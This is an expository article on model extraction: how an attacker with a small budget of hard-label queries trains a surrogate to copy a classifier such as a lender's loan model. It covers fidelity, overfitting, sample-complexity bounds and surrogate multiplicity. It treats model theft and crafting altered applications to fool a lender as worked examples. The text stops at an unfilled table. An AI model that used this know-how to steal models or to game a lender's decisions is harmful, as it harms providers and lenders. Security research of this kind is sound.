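# Overfitting in surrogate models trained on few queried labels, and when simple surrogates copy a classifier better

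## How a classifier is copied through its answers

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model from the answers it returns. The attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internals or training data. Many of these attacks are on classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The classifier under attack is called the target (also victim or oracle), and the model the attacker trains to imitate it is called the surrogate (also substitute, clone or thief).

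Companies offer predictions over the internet and charge by the query, which gives attackers a chance to copy the models behind them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, list health care and finance among the sectors that use such services. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked the services of Amazon and BigML, a machine-learning platform. They targeted models they had trained in their own accounts, and their copies matched these models on every input they tested.

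Suppose a lender's classifier takes 20 numbers about an applicant, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job, and returns the class "repays" or "defaults". An outsider can submit 500 applications and see only the class for each. UCI's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* is a similar public data set of 1,000 loan customers, each with 20 features and a good or bad rating, though some of the features are categories.

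### From inputs to a tested surrogate

The attacker needs inputs to send. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on image classifiers, sorts attackers by the data they have: data from the same distribution as the target's training data, data from the same problem domain but a different distribution, unrelated data, or no real data. Against the loan classifier, these attackers might respectively send old applications to the same lender, applications to a bank in another country, records unrelated to credit, and made-up numbers.

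The attacker then sends each input to the target and records the answer. The query budget, n, is the maximum number of inputs whose answers the attacker can obtain, here 500. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that an attack may need fewer queries than its budget allows. A budget of 500 is very small by the standards of their field, since the lowest bracket in their review runs up to 10,000 queries and the highest starts at a million. Work on tables of numbers and categories uses smaller budgets. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 100 queries for a data set of 569 rows and 1,000 for each of five larger ones.

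Queries often cost too little for price to be what keeps the budget low. In 2016 Google's minimum charge was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, according to Tramèr and colleagues, so 500 would have cost 25 cents. Another reason to limit queries is that a user who sends too many is more likely to attract the provider's attention, according to *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020).

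A hard label gives only the predicted class, such as "defaults". A soft label gives a probability for each class, say 0.52 for "defaults" and 0.48 for "repays", which also shows that the applicant is a borderline case. The lender returns hard labels, so each query yields at most one bit of information. Tramèr and colleagues copied a BigML decision tree for the German Credit data with 1,150 queries, but their attack relied on the confidence value that BigML supplied with every answer. The loan attacker has less than half as many queries and no confidence values.

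The 500 inputs and their answers form the training set. A training algorithm adjusts the surrogate to reduce its loss, an average penalty for mismatches between the surrogate's outputs and the recorded answers. Most algorithms can also apply regularisation, which is any device that favours simpler solutions over a closer fit. A common form adds a penalty on large weights. With f for the target, s for the surrogate, w for the surrogate's weights and ℓ for the penalty on a single mismatch, the algorithm then minimises

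(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(s(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)) + λ‖w‖².

A larger λ keeps the weights closer to zero, so the surrogate may miss some of the 500 answers it could otherwise have matched.

To find out how good the copy is, the attacker compares it with the target on a held-out set of inputs not used in training. Agreement on the training set is a poor guide because a flexible surrogate can overfit, matching every answer there but disagreeing with the target on other inputs. Magara and colleagues therefore measure agreement on data that share no rows with the attacker's queries. For a real attacker, testing uses up some of the limited queries. If the limit is 500 applications, setting aside 100 for testing leaves 400 for training. Researchers who own the target can test on as many inputs as they like. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), which includes experiments on two sets of credit data,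 trains a new surrogate after every 50 additional answers to produce a curve of agreement against the number of queries.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Two different scores go by the name of success. For N held-out inputs x₁, …, x_N with true classes y₁, …, y_N,

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[s(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[s(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the true class. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same class as the target, right or wrong. Ten applicants are enough to pull the two apart.

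| Applicant | What happened | Target | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repays | repays | repays | defaults |
| 2, 3, 4 | repays | repays | repays | repays |
| 5 | repays | defaults | defaults | repays |
| 6 | defaults | repays | repays | defaults |
| 7, 8, 9 | defaults | defaults | defaults | defaults |
| 10 | defaults | defaults | repays | defaults |

The target classifies eight of the ten loans correctly. Surrogate A reproduces both of the target's mistakes and adds one of its own, so its fidelity is 90% and its accuracy is 70%. Surrogate B avoids both of those mistakes but makes a different one, so its fidelity is 70% and its accuracy is 90%. A is therefore the better copy, even though B classifies more loans correctly.

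A surrogate's fidelity can't fall below its accuracy plus the target's accuracy minus 1, because the two models agree wherever both are right. Surrogate B is exactly at this minimum (0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7). If both models were 95% accurate, they would have to agree on at least 90% of inputs. The distinction between fidelity and accuracy therefore matters most when the target is often wrong, and lenders may have reason to accept more errors. UCI's documentation for the German Credit data treats rating a bad customer good as five times worse than rating a good customer bad. A lender that trains its classifier with this weighting will reject many people who would have repaid, and a faithful surrogate has to reject them too.

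Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement both on test data that resemble the training data and on points drawn uniformly from the input space. For the loan classifier, uniform draws would include impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 40 years in the same job. A surrogate with 95% fidelity on real applicants may do far worse on these cases, but an attacker interested only in real applicants can ignore them.

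### What the attacker is after

A competitor that wants a cheap replacement for the lender's service cares about accuracy. It has no use for the lender's mistakes, so it would choose surrogate B. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls this motive theft and contrasts it with reconnaissance, where the attacker studies the copy to prepare an attack on the original. Someone who wants to know how this lender decides, including when it wrongly refuses applicants, needs fidelity and would choose surrogate A.

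Jagielski and colleagues argue that close agreement with the target also helps anyone who plans a further attack. A dishonest loan broker could change the figures in an application, without querying the target, until the surrogate's output switches to "repays", and only then submit the altered version to the lender. This works only if the target's answer switches too, and the success rate of such altered inputs against the target is known as transfer. Other attackers might use the surrogate to infer whether a given person's record was in the lender's training data.

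The strictest goal possible with only input-output access is exact equivalence, meaning s(x) = f(x) for every possible input x, including inputs that no real applicant could have. Nobody can guarantee this for the loan classifier. Five hundred two-valued answers can produce at most 2⁵⁰⁰ different records, while there are infinitely many classifiers even among those with a flat boundary in 20 real-valued features. Richer answers help when the target has a simple, known form, since the attacker can then solve equations for its parameters, but they do not solve the problem in general. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks that can be extracted exactly only with a number of queries exponential in their width, even when the networks return raw scores.

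The same paper also tested how closely ordinary training can copy a target. The researchers used the target to label a training set from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and trained new networks on it. Some of these networks had the same random starting values and order of training examples as the target, and the researchers reported that the only remaining source of variation was the graphics hardware. These networks still matched the target on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of uniformly random inputs. Fidelity on realistic inputs is therefore the sensible goal for a surrogate that learns from answers, and the measure to use when judging whether a simple surrogate copies better than a complicated one.

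### The candidates

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that almost any learner can serve as a surrogate. Five kinds cover the range from very simple to very large.

Logistic regression multiplies each of the 20 features by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). The weights and b are its 21 parameters. Its boundary between the two classes is flat, the equivalent in 20 dimensions of a straight line in two.

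A decision tree puts each applicant through a series of threshold tests, such as whether income exceeds 30,000, until the applicant reaches a leaf, which assigns a class. The tree surrogate in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* has a depth of 5, so it can have at most 32 leaves.

A small neural network passes the features through a layer of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a non-linear function to it, so the boundary can bend. Even with only 32 units, the network has 705 parameters, which is more than the number of answers the attacker has.

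A deep network stacks several such layers. Four layers of 256 units hold about 203,000 parameters. If the attacker trains the network from scratch, these parameters start at random values and are adjusted using only the 500 answers. Such training can need many answers. Jagielski and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, surrogates trained only on queried answers reached a fidelity of 53.6% with 250 queries, 74.0% with 1,000 and 87.4% with 4,000. These figures do not carry over to the loan classifier, because photographs in ten classes are much harder to classify than sets of 20 numbers in two classes.

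A pretrained network has already learned from other data before the attacker sends any queries. The best-known example for tables is TabPFN. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it on around 100 million synthetic data sets, each with some labels hidden for the network to predict. A user supplies a new table of labelled and unlabelled rows, and the network predicts the missing labels in a single pass without changing its parameters. The loan attacker would supply the 500 applications and the lender's answers as the labelled rows. Hollmann and colleagues report that TabPFN beat tuned tree ensembles on their benchmarks of tables with up to 10,000 rows.

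Prior Labs, the developer of TabPFN, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that its classification model grew from 7 million parameters in version 2 to 220 million in version 3.5, and that the newest release leads seven benchmarks. But *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports no advantage for such models on medical data. All of these results also measure accuracy on labels that did not come from another classifier, so they are only indirect evidence about fidelity.

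Published extraction results do not settle which surrogate copies best either, because the target often changes along with the surrogate. With 1,000 queries on a data set of handwritten digits, Magara and colleagues obtained a fidelity of 86.1% with logistic regression and 49.6% with a decision tree. But each surrogate was copying a target of its own kind, and both learned from soft labels. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) comes closer to a fair comparison because it attacks trees and forests both with surrogates of the target's own kind and with a neural network. The loan attacker has to choose a surrogate without knowing what kind of model the lender uses.

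With only 500 answers, logistic regression may copy the loan classifier better than the deep network does, even though the deep network can represent almost any boundary the classifier might have. The 500 points are thinly scattered in a space of 20 dimensions, so a great many settings of the deep network's 203,000 parameters reproduce every answer but disagree with one another between the points. The answers alone give no reason to prefer the setting that training happens to find. They constrain logistic regression much more tightly. If the lender's boundary bends, logistic regression's flat boundary will get some applicants wrong however many answers it is trained on, but this error may be smaller than the deep network's error between the points. The five surrogates can't be ranked simply by size, because the pretrained network is by far the largest but fits none of its parameters to the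 500 answers. Its predictions between the points depend on what it learned beforehand, which may match the loan classifier well or badly.

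## What overfitting means when the labels come from another model

Textbooks often describe overfitting as fitting noise. A bank that trains a classifier on past loans has noisy labels, because one applicant may repay while another with the same 20 numbers loses a job and defaults. A flexible model can bend its boundary around the second applicant, and the bend will then misclassify similar people in future. This is why the usual advice is to prefer a smoother boundary, even if it gets some training labels wrong.

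A surrogate's labels contain no such noise if the target is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. The loan classifier puts both of these applicants in the same class. It is wrong about one of them, but every recorded label is correct for the attacker's purpose, which is only to learn what the classifier outputs.

Matching all 500 answers is therefore no fault in itself. A surrogate that misses one of them is certain to disagree with the target on that applicant. But many surrogates match all 500 and disagree elsewhere, so overfitting shows up as a gap between agreement on the queries x₁, …, xₙ and fidelity on new inputs of the same kind:

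gap = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[s(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)] − fidelity

### Five answers and two surrogates

Suppose the lender looks only at income, in thousands, and all incomes between 0 and 100 are equally common. The target returns "repays" for incomes of 48 or more and "defaults" for lower ones. The attacker, who doesn't know this rule, sends five incomes: 10, 30, 45, 60 and 90.

One surrogate is a single threshold, which the attacker places at 52.5, midway between the highest income that received "defaults" and the lowest that received "repays". The other surrogate can switch class any number of times. It returns "repays" for incomes between 15 and 25 and from 50 upwards, except between 70 and 80.

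| Income | Queried | Target | Threshold surrogate | Flexible surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | defaults | defaults | defaults |
| 20 | no | defaults | defaults | repays |
| 30 | yes | defaults | defaults | defaults |
| 45 | yes | defaults | defaults | defaults |
| 50 | no | repays | defaults | repays |
| 60 | yes | repays | repays | repays |
| 75 | no | repays | repays | defaults |
| 90 | yes | repays | repays | repays |

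Both surrogates match all five answers. The threshold surrogate disagrees with the target only between 48 and 52.5, so its fidelity is 95.5%. The flexible surrogate disagrees on 22% of applicants, so its fidelity is 78%. Its main switch, at 50, is closer to the target's than the threshold surrogate's is. Nearly all of its disagreement comes from the two extra bands, which were not needed to match the five answers.

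Any threshold that fits the answers lies between 45 and 60, and even the worst of them disagrees with the target on only 12% of applicants, so the threshold surrogate's result was not just luck. A flexible surrogate can fit the answers perfectly and have a fidelity of 100%, if it is identical to the target, or 0%, if it is wrong at every income except the five queried. Which one the attacker gets depends on the training algorithm, its random starting values and the order of the examples, none of which carries any information about the lender. A sixth query at 75 would eliminate the flexible surrogate in the table, but not a similar one with its band moved to 62–72.

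Choosing the threshold still relies on an assumption about the lender's rule. If the lender treated incomes of 15–25 and 70–80 as exceptions, the five answers would be the same, but the threshold surrogate's fidelity would be 75.5% and the flexible surrogate's 98%.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, call this an identifiability problem, meaning that the training data are not enough to tell faithful copies from unfaithful ones. They studied distillation, where a developer trains a "student" network on the outputs of a "teacher" network, usually with full access to the teacher.

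A severe identifiability problem can still do little harm to fidelity. To prove that some networks are hard to extract exactly, Jagielski and colleagues divided the input space into boxes. Two features with 256 possible values each give 65,536 boxes, and for each box there is a possible target that returns a non-zero score only inside it. A query that returns zero rules out at most one of these targets, so 500 such queries leave at least 65,036. But a surrogate that always returns zero would agree with any of them on all but one in 65,536 uniformly drawn inputs. Fidelity depends on how much the surrogates that fit the queried labels disagree on the inputs the attacker cares about.

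### Other causes of low fidelity

A surrogate may be too simple for the target. Suppose the lender also rejects incomes above 80, so the query at 90 returns "defaults". No single threshold can match the answers at 45, 60 and 90, and the best one agrees with the target on 80% of applicants however many labels the attacker collects. The disagreement on the other 20% is approximation error, whereas overfitting adds to estimation error, which shrinks with more labels. An attacker can usually detect that a surrogate is too simple because it gets some of its training labels wrong.

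Failed training can produce the same symptom. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Stanton and colleagues trained students with the same architecture as the teacher. These students could in principle have matched the teacher perfectly, but they didn't. The researchers point to optimisation as a key reason, because the students failed to match the teacher even on the training images. So an attacker whose surrogate misses answers doesn't necessarily need a larger one.

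Low fidelity can also come from queries that don't resemble the test inputs. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) copied a pretrained CIFAR-10 classifier using pictures from an image generator. Fidelity on real photographs rose from 67.1% with 1,000 queries to only 74.0% with 45,000. When the queries were real CIFAR-10 photographs, the same kind of surrogate went from 82.7% to 95.4%. The surrogate trained on 45,000 generated pictures agreed with the target on 97.5% of held-out generated pictures, so it had learned to copy the target on that kind of input, and more such queries would have done little for its fidelity on real photographs.

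Finally, the target may add noise to its answers as a defence. If it flips some of them at random, the surrogate can again overfit in the textbook sense, by fitting noise in the labels. Suppose a flip makes the target answer "repays" for an income of 30. A flexible surrogate will predict "repays" in a band around 30 to match this answer, while a threshold surrogate can't match it without getting others wrong. The attacker could detect random flips by sending the same input twice, which takes an extra query, but this fails if the target always alters its answer to a given input in the same way.

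Lenders can't add much noise without giving real customers wrong answers. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences that changed about 1% of the predicted labels. At that rate, the loan attacker would receive about five altered answers out of 500. In most cases, the surrogate's performance fell by no more than 1%.

### Randomness in training

Even with plenty of labels and suitable queries, two training runs can produce different surrogates. In their Fashion-MNIST experiment, Jagielski and colleagues also trained surrogates that shared only the target's random starting values, only its order of training examples, or neither. They trained every surrogate on the target's answers for its own training set and repeated each run ten times.

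| Shared with the target | Test images | Images altered to mislead the target | Uniformly random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values and order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting values only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

A real attacker would share neither source of randomness with the target, so their surrogate would agree with it on about 93.4% of test images and 60% of random inputs. Sharing both raised agreement by 5.5 points on random inputs but by only 0.3 points on test images. A shortage of labels can't explain the disagreement on the other 6.6% of test images, because the surrogate had the target's answer for every image the target was trained on. The training procedure doesn't produce the same function each time. The labels may also have differed slightly, because the surrogates learned from the target's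 answers and the target presumably learned from the true classes, so the two would have had different labels for any training image the target got wrong.

The disagreement was mostly on unusual images. Jagielski and colleagues used several measures to rank the test images by how typical they were of their class. By the best measure, nearly all of their 90 surrogates agreed on the class of each image in roughly the most typical half.

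Agreement can exceed 93.4% with other networks and sets of queries. Stanton and colleagues trained a small teacher on only 200 images of handwritten digits, then trained an identical student network on the teacher's outputs for 60,000 digits plus up to 698,000 further images of handwriting. With enough examples, the two agreed on more than 99% of test images. The student had hundreds of times more labels than the teacher, far more than someone with 500 queries could obtain.

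An attacker can roughly gauge the problem without any more queries by training two surrogates on the same answers with different random seeds. If the surrogates disagree on a share d of new inputs, at least one must differ from the target on each of those inputs, so their average fidelity is at most 1 − d/2. For example, two surrogates that disagree on 20% of applicants can't average more than 90% fidelity. Few labels and training randomness both produce such disagreement, but if it shrinks substantially as labels are added, the shortage of labels was a large part of the cause.

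Agreement between surrogates is weak evidence that they are right, because they can all be wrong in the same way. Pape, Däubener and colleagues (2023), in *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models*, copied image classifiers using the target's outputs for half of a standard training set. They combined the predictions of several surrogates, hoping that their individual errors would cancel out. The best combination beat the better of two single networks by at most 1.8 percentage points. Most of the combined networks had converged to similar predictions during training, so there were few individual errors to cancel.

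This result is evidence against the idea that the predictions of surrogates trained on the same answers always vary widely. But Pape and colleagues had tens of thousands of labels and started from pretrained networks, and in most of their combinations only the final layers differed. Predictions varied more when they combined six different architectures. Deep networks trained from scratch on 500 answers have much less in common, so their predictions may vary far more.

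### Copying the target's mistakes

Some of the target's answers are harder to copy than others. Oliynyk and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers with surrogates of the same architecture and 45,000 queries, and calculated separately how often the surrogate reproduced the target's correct and incorrect predictions. If a is the target's accuracy, F the fidelity and J the share of test images that both models classify correctly, then

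share of correct predictions reproduced = J / a

share of mistakes reproduced = (F − J) / (1 − a)

A mistake counts as reproduced only if the surrogate gives the same wrong class as the model it copies. The last column below follows from the accuracy figures in the same paper.

| Target | Target's accuracy | Correct predictions reproduced | Mistakes reproduced | Mistakes replaced by the true class |
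|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, a smaller network | 91.8% | 94.8% | 43.6% | 39% |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 93.6% | 98.4% | 21.1% | 71% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.1% | 98.2% | 51.4% | 39% |

The surrogates reproduced almost all of the correct predictions but only 21% to 51% of the mistakes. Correct predictions usually reflect patterns that any competent network would learn from these images, whereas a mistake often depends on accidents of the target's own training, and few of the target's other answers help the surrogate predict it. The surrogate that copied the fewest mistakes was pretrained while its target was not, and Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that this mismatch was the reason. That surrogate was also more accurate than its target (96.7% against 93.6%), which is a drawback for an attacker who wants fidelity.

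High fidelity can therefore reflect how well both models classify more than how well one copies the other. To control for this, Stanton and colleagues propose training a second student in the same way from a different teacher and checking how often it agrees with the first teacher. If it agrees about as often as the first student does, the first student's agreement comes from general competence.

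When labels are few, the surrogate disagrees with the target mainly on images that the target classifies correctly. In the same paper's results for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the surrogate trained with 1,000 queries disagreed with the target on 21.3% of test images, and the target had classified about 80% of these correctly. With 45,000 queries, disagreement fell to 6.5%, and about 78% of that was on the target's mistakes. The extra labels removed most of the surrogate's errors on images the target classified correctly, but barely changed the disagreement on the target's mistakes. An attacker with a small query budget still has most of the first kind of error to remove, and a better choice of surrogate can reduce it.

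An attacker tends to reach lower fidelity when the target is less accurate, but fidelity can exceed the target's accuracy. Although Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits fidelity, Pape and colleagues reached 87.0% fidelity to a target with 83.6% accuracy, which is possible only if the surrogate reproduces some of the target's mistakes.

### Similar fidelity, different decisions

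Surrogates with nearly the same fidelity can still treat individual applicants differently. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied this using the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose error is within a small margin ε of a reference model's. Their reference model h₀ is a surrogate obtained by model extraction. They use three measures of how much the other models h in the set differ from it:

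- Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single model in the set disagrees with h₀.
- Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set disagrees with h₀.
- Rashomon Capacity measures how widely the predicted probabilities for an input vary across the set.

The researchers trained a target model on each of three tasks from US census data: predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, has a job, or has stayed in the same home for a year. They extracted each target with two attacks. The target and surrogate were both networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The researchers generated alternatives to the surrogate using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, and sampled 5,000 variants at each of ten rates from 1% to 10%. The ambiguity and discrepancy figures below are for dropout rates of up to 3%.

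| Task | Fidelity | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | above 91% with one attack, mostly above 85% with the other | 20–74% | 8–10% |
| Employment | above 94% | 28–65% | 3.8–5% |
| Same home | above 94% | 40–100% | close to 0 |

The high ambiguity figures depend heavily on the number of variants. If each of 5,000 variants disagreed with the surrogate on a different 0.02% of people, ambiguity would be 100% even though any two models were almost identical. The results for the third task look much like this. Discrepancy is the better guide to fidelity because the fidelity of any model in the set differs from the reference surrogate's by at most the discrepancy. For the income task, replacing the surrogate with another model from the set could change the decision for up to one person in ten.

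Baltz and colleagues found the same combination in other kinds of data. For a chest X-ray classifier, fidelity stayed close to 96% at every dropout rate and discrepancy stayed below 4.4%, while ambiguity ranged from 30% to 74%. For the income task, Rashomon Capacity rose from 0.22 to 0.69 under one attack. These values are hard to interpret because the paper's formula raises 2 to the power of a capacity that can't be negative, so the result should be at least 1. The reported values may be the exponent alone.

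Models can also differ in ways that none of these measures capture. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes models that give the same class for the same input but appear to rely on different features. A surrogate could therefore mislead an attacker who wants to know why the lender rejects people, even if it predicts the rejections correctly.

High fidelity also doesn't ensure that a surrogate treats a small group as the target does. If a group makes up 10% of applicants, a surrogate could disagree with the target on every member of the group and still have a fidelity of 90%. Baltz and colleagues compared outcomes for white and Black people in the census data using four fairness measures. Two of these were statistical parity, the difference between the groups in the share who receive the positive prediction, and equal opportunity, the same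 difference among only people whose true label is positive. Both varied across the sampled surrogates under one of the attacks, but the paper shows by how much only in plots. It is also inconsistent about where fairness varied most, listing income and employment in the results section but income and staying in the same home in the discussion.

The evidence on multiplicity has a more basic weakness. For each data set, the experiment used one target and one extraction per attack, and it produced all the alternatives by perturbing a single surrogate, without any fresh training runs. It therefore shows that near-equal surrogates exist, but not how often an attacker would end up with each one. Baltz and colleagues argue that their method probably underestimates the variety because it searches only near one surrogate. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI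 Act* (2026) supports a broader search because it found that a set of comparably good models needs to include variation in both the training data and the model to capture the relevant conflicts. For the loan attacker, that would mean retraining on different samples of 500 applicants and with different kinds of surrogate.

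## How capacity and the number of labels trade off

An attacker who must settle on one kind of surrogate has two causes of disagreement to balance. Let S be the set of all surrogates of one kind, such as every logistic regression on the loan classifier's 20 features. Let s* be the member of S with the highest fidelity, and ŝ the member that the attacker gets by training on n answers. Then

1 − fidelity(ŝ) = [1 − fidelity(s*)] + [fidelity(s*) − fidelity(ŝ)]

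The first bracket is the approximation error, which depends only on S and the target, so more labels don't reduce it. The second bracket is the estimation error, which comes from using only n labels to choose the surrogate.

The lender from the earlier example looks only at income and rejects anyone below 48 or above 80. The best single threshold is at 48, and its approximation error is 20%. With answers for incomes of 10, 30, 45, 60 and 90, the attacker might put the threshold at 52.5. This threshold gets only the answer at 90 wrong and disagrees with the lender on 24.5% of applicants, so its estimation error is 4.5 points. A threshold at 95 also gets only one answer wrong, at 60, but it disagrees with the lender on 37% of applicants, so its estimation error is 17 points. Since both thresholds get one answer wrong, the attacker can't tell from these five answers which is better.

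A more flexible class of surrogates usually has lower approximation error because it includes more possible decision boundaries. Its estimation error is usually higher because training has to choose among more candidates using the same queried labels.

### VC dimension and the standard rates

Saying how much higher requires a measure of capacity, and the classic one is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. With two classes, a group of k inputs can be labelled in 2ᵏ ways, and S shatters the group if, for each labelling, it contains a surrogate that produces it. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest group that S shatters.

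Thresholds on income have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single income either class, but no threshold returns "repays" for the lower of two incomes and "defaults" for the higher. Rules that start at "defaults" and may switch class up to ten times as income rises have a VC dimension of 10, and with unlimited switches it is infinite. For flat boundaries, the VC dimension is the number of features plus one, so it is 21 for logistic regression on the loan data.

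Suppose the attacker draws the queries at random from the same distribution as the test inputs and receives hard labels. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, set out the standard results for this kind of learning. If S contains the target, any member of S that matches all n answers has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a disagreement of at most the order of

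(d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n

The surrogate's disagreement with the classifier is roughly d/n, where d is the surrogate's capacity and n is the number of labels, so doubling the labels halves the disagreement. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed a factor of ln(n/d) from the worst-case guarantee by taking a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. That factor is about 3.2 for logistic regression with 500 labels, but in practice Pape and colleagues gained little by combining surrogates.

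If S does not contain the target, the estimation error can be on the order of √(d/n), and halving it then takes four times as many labels, because the attacker can no longer discard a surrogate for a single mismatch. When a perfect copy exists, a surrogate that disagrees with the target on 2% of applicants has only about a 1 in 24,000 chance of matching 500 random answers. When every candidate makes mistakes, the attacker has to tell a surrogate that is wrong on 6% of applicants from one wrong on 8%. Over 500 answers, they would be expected to produce 30 and 40 mismatches, and chance alone typically moves each count by five or six.

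Hanneke and colleagues also give a bound that connects these two cases. With τ for the approximation error and the term for δ left out, the estimation error is at most of the order of

√(τ d ln(1/τ) / n) + d ln(n/d) / n

A surrogate that can nearly represent the target therefore learns at nearly the fast rate. *MISLEADER* (2025), which proposes a defence against extraction, also gives a bound for attackers that shrinks as 1/√n. The bound measures capacity by Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the functions in a set can match random labels on the given inputs.

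The slow rate can apply to extraction even though a deterministic target adds no noise to its answers. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) covers this setting, in which a fixed function outside S supplies the labels. The result depends on the diameter of S, the largest number of inputs on which two of its members can disagree. Flat boundaries on real-valued features have an infinite diameter, so the number of labels needed to bring the estimation error down to ε still grows as 1/ε² in the worst case.

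When the diameter K is finite, Ben-David and colleagues proved that about K^(1/3) d^(2/3) / ε labels are enough, apart from logarithmic factors and terms for δ. Their learning algorithm both memorises answers and fits a member of S. However, K can be large even with few features. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 distinct applicants, and two flat boundaries can disagree on all of them, so K can be 1,048,576. With that K and d = 21, and ignoring constants, the new bound is lower than √(d/n) only above about 28,000 labels.

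Their proof that the bound can't be much improved shows why a deterministic target helps so little. It spreads a small share of the probability over many rare inputs and fixes the class of each with one flip of a slightly biased coin. Memorising the answer for one input therefore reveals almost nothing about the others. A surrogate too simple to represent an intricate fixed rule can face something like noisy labels, even though every answer from the lender is correct.

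### Extraction as a learning problem

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, gave a formal account of extraction that lets these results carry over. In their extraction experiment, the adversary knows a set of models F and can query a server that holds one of them, f*. After at most q queries, the adversary outputs a model f̂. The attempt succeeds if Err(f̂) ≤ ε, where Err is an error measure chosen in advance. An adversary implements an ε-extraction attack with complexity q and confidence γ if

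Pr[Err(f̂) ≤ ε] ≥ γ for every f* in F.

Suppose Err is 1 − fidelity, ε = 0.05, q = 500 and γ = 0.9. The loan attacker would then have to reach at least 95% fidelity in at least nine out of ten attempts, whichever model in F the lender uses.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that extraction is a form of active learning, in which the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. Suppose an algorithm that makes up its own inputs can learn any member of F to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, from q labels. Running it against the server is then an ε-extraction attack with complexity q and confidence 1 − δ. The attacker can also choose queries at random, so the rates above apply to extraction directly. For a flat boundary, choosing queries well can reduce the number of labels needed from about d/ε to on the order of d log(1/ε).

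This account assumes that the adversary knows F and that the target belongs to it. The approximation error is then zero, so the adversary doesn't have to choose between a simple and a flexible surrogate. The loan attacker doesn't know what kind of model the lender uses. A bound that Chandrasekaran and colleagues discuss in connection with defences fits this case better. A passive learner needs on the order of d(ν + ε)/ε² labels to come within ε of a model whose error is ν. Without constants and logarithms, this is 4,200 labels if ε is 2% and ν is 6%, the approximation error assumed here for logistic regression. If ν is 0, it is 1,050.

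For deep targets, the framework is little help in estimating how many queries are needed. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, cite it as grounds for believing that a sufficient number of queries exists, but they had to find one by experiment and settled on about 8 million for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The rate for a target inside the surrogate's class is easier to check. In *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, Gaikwad (2026) trained logistic regression surrogates on random hard-label answers from logistic regression targets. One target predicted income from 68 census features, so the VC dimension is 69. The last column below is d/(2n), a rough stand-in for the rate.

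| Labels | Measured disagreement | 69/(2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.2% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The formula is too pessimistic throughout, and far too pessimistic when there are fewer labels than features. From 1,000 labels onwards it is within a factor of 1.5. Over the whole range, Gaikwad fitted disagreement as proportional to n^(−α), with α = 0.80 for this task and between 0.32 and 1.12 across all seven tasks in the paper. Gaikwad expected α to be about 0.5 because logistic regression minimises a smooth loss and not the number of mismatches. The census figures suggest that the low exponents also arise because disagreement falls slowly until the labels clearly outnumber the features. Between 1,000 and 5,000 labels, it fell almost in proportion to 1/n.

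### An illustrative crossover

The numbers in this example are illustrative and come from no experiment. Suppose that logistic regression has an approximation error of 6% on the loan classifier and a capacity of 21. A flexible surrogate has an approximation error of only 1% but a capacity of 300. If the estimation error is d/(2n) for both, the disagreement with the target is

simple surrogate: 0.06 + 21/(2n)

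flexible surrogate: 0.01 + 300/(2n)

| Labels | Fidelity of the simple surrogate | Fidelity of the flexible surrogate |
|---|---|---|
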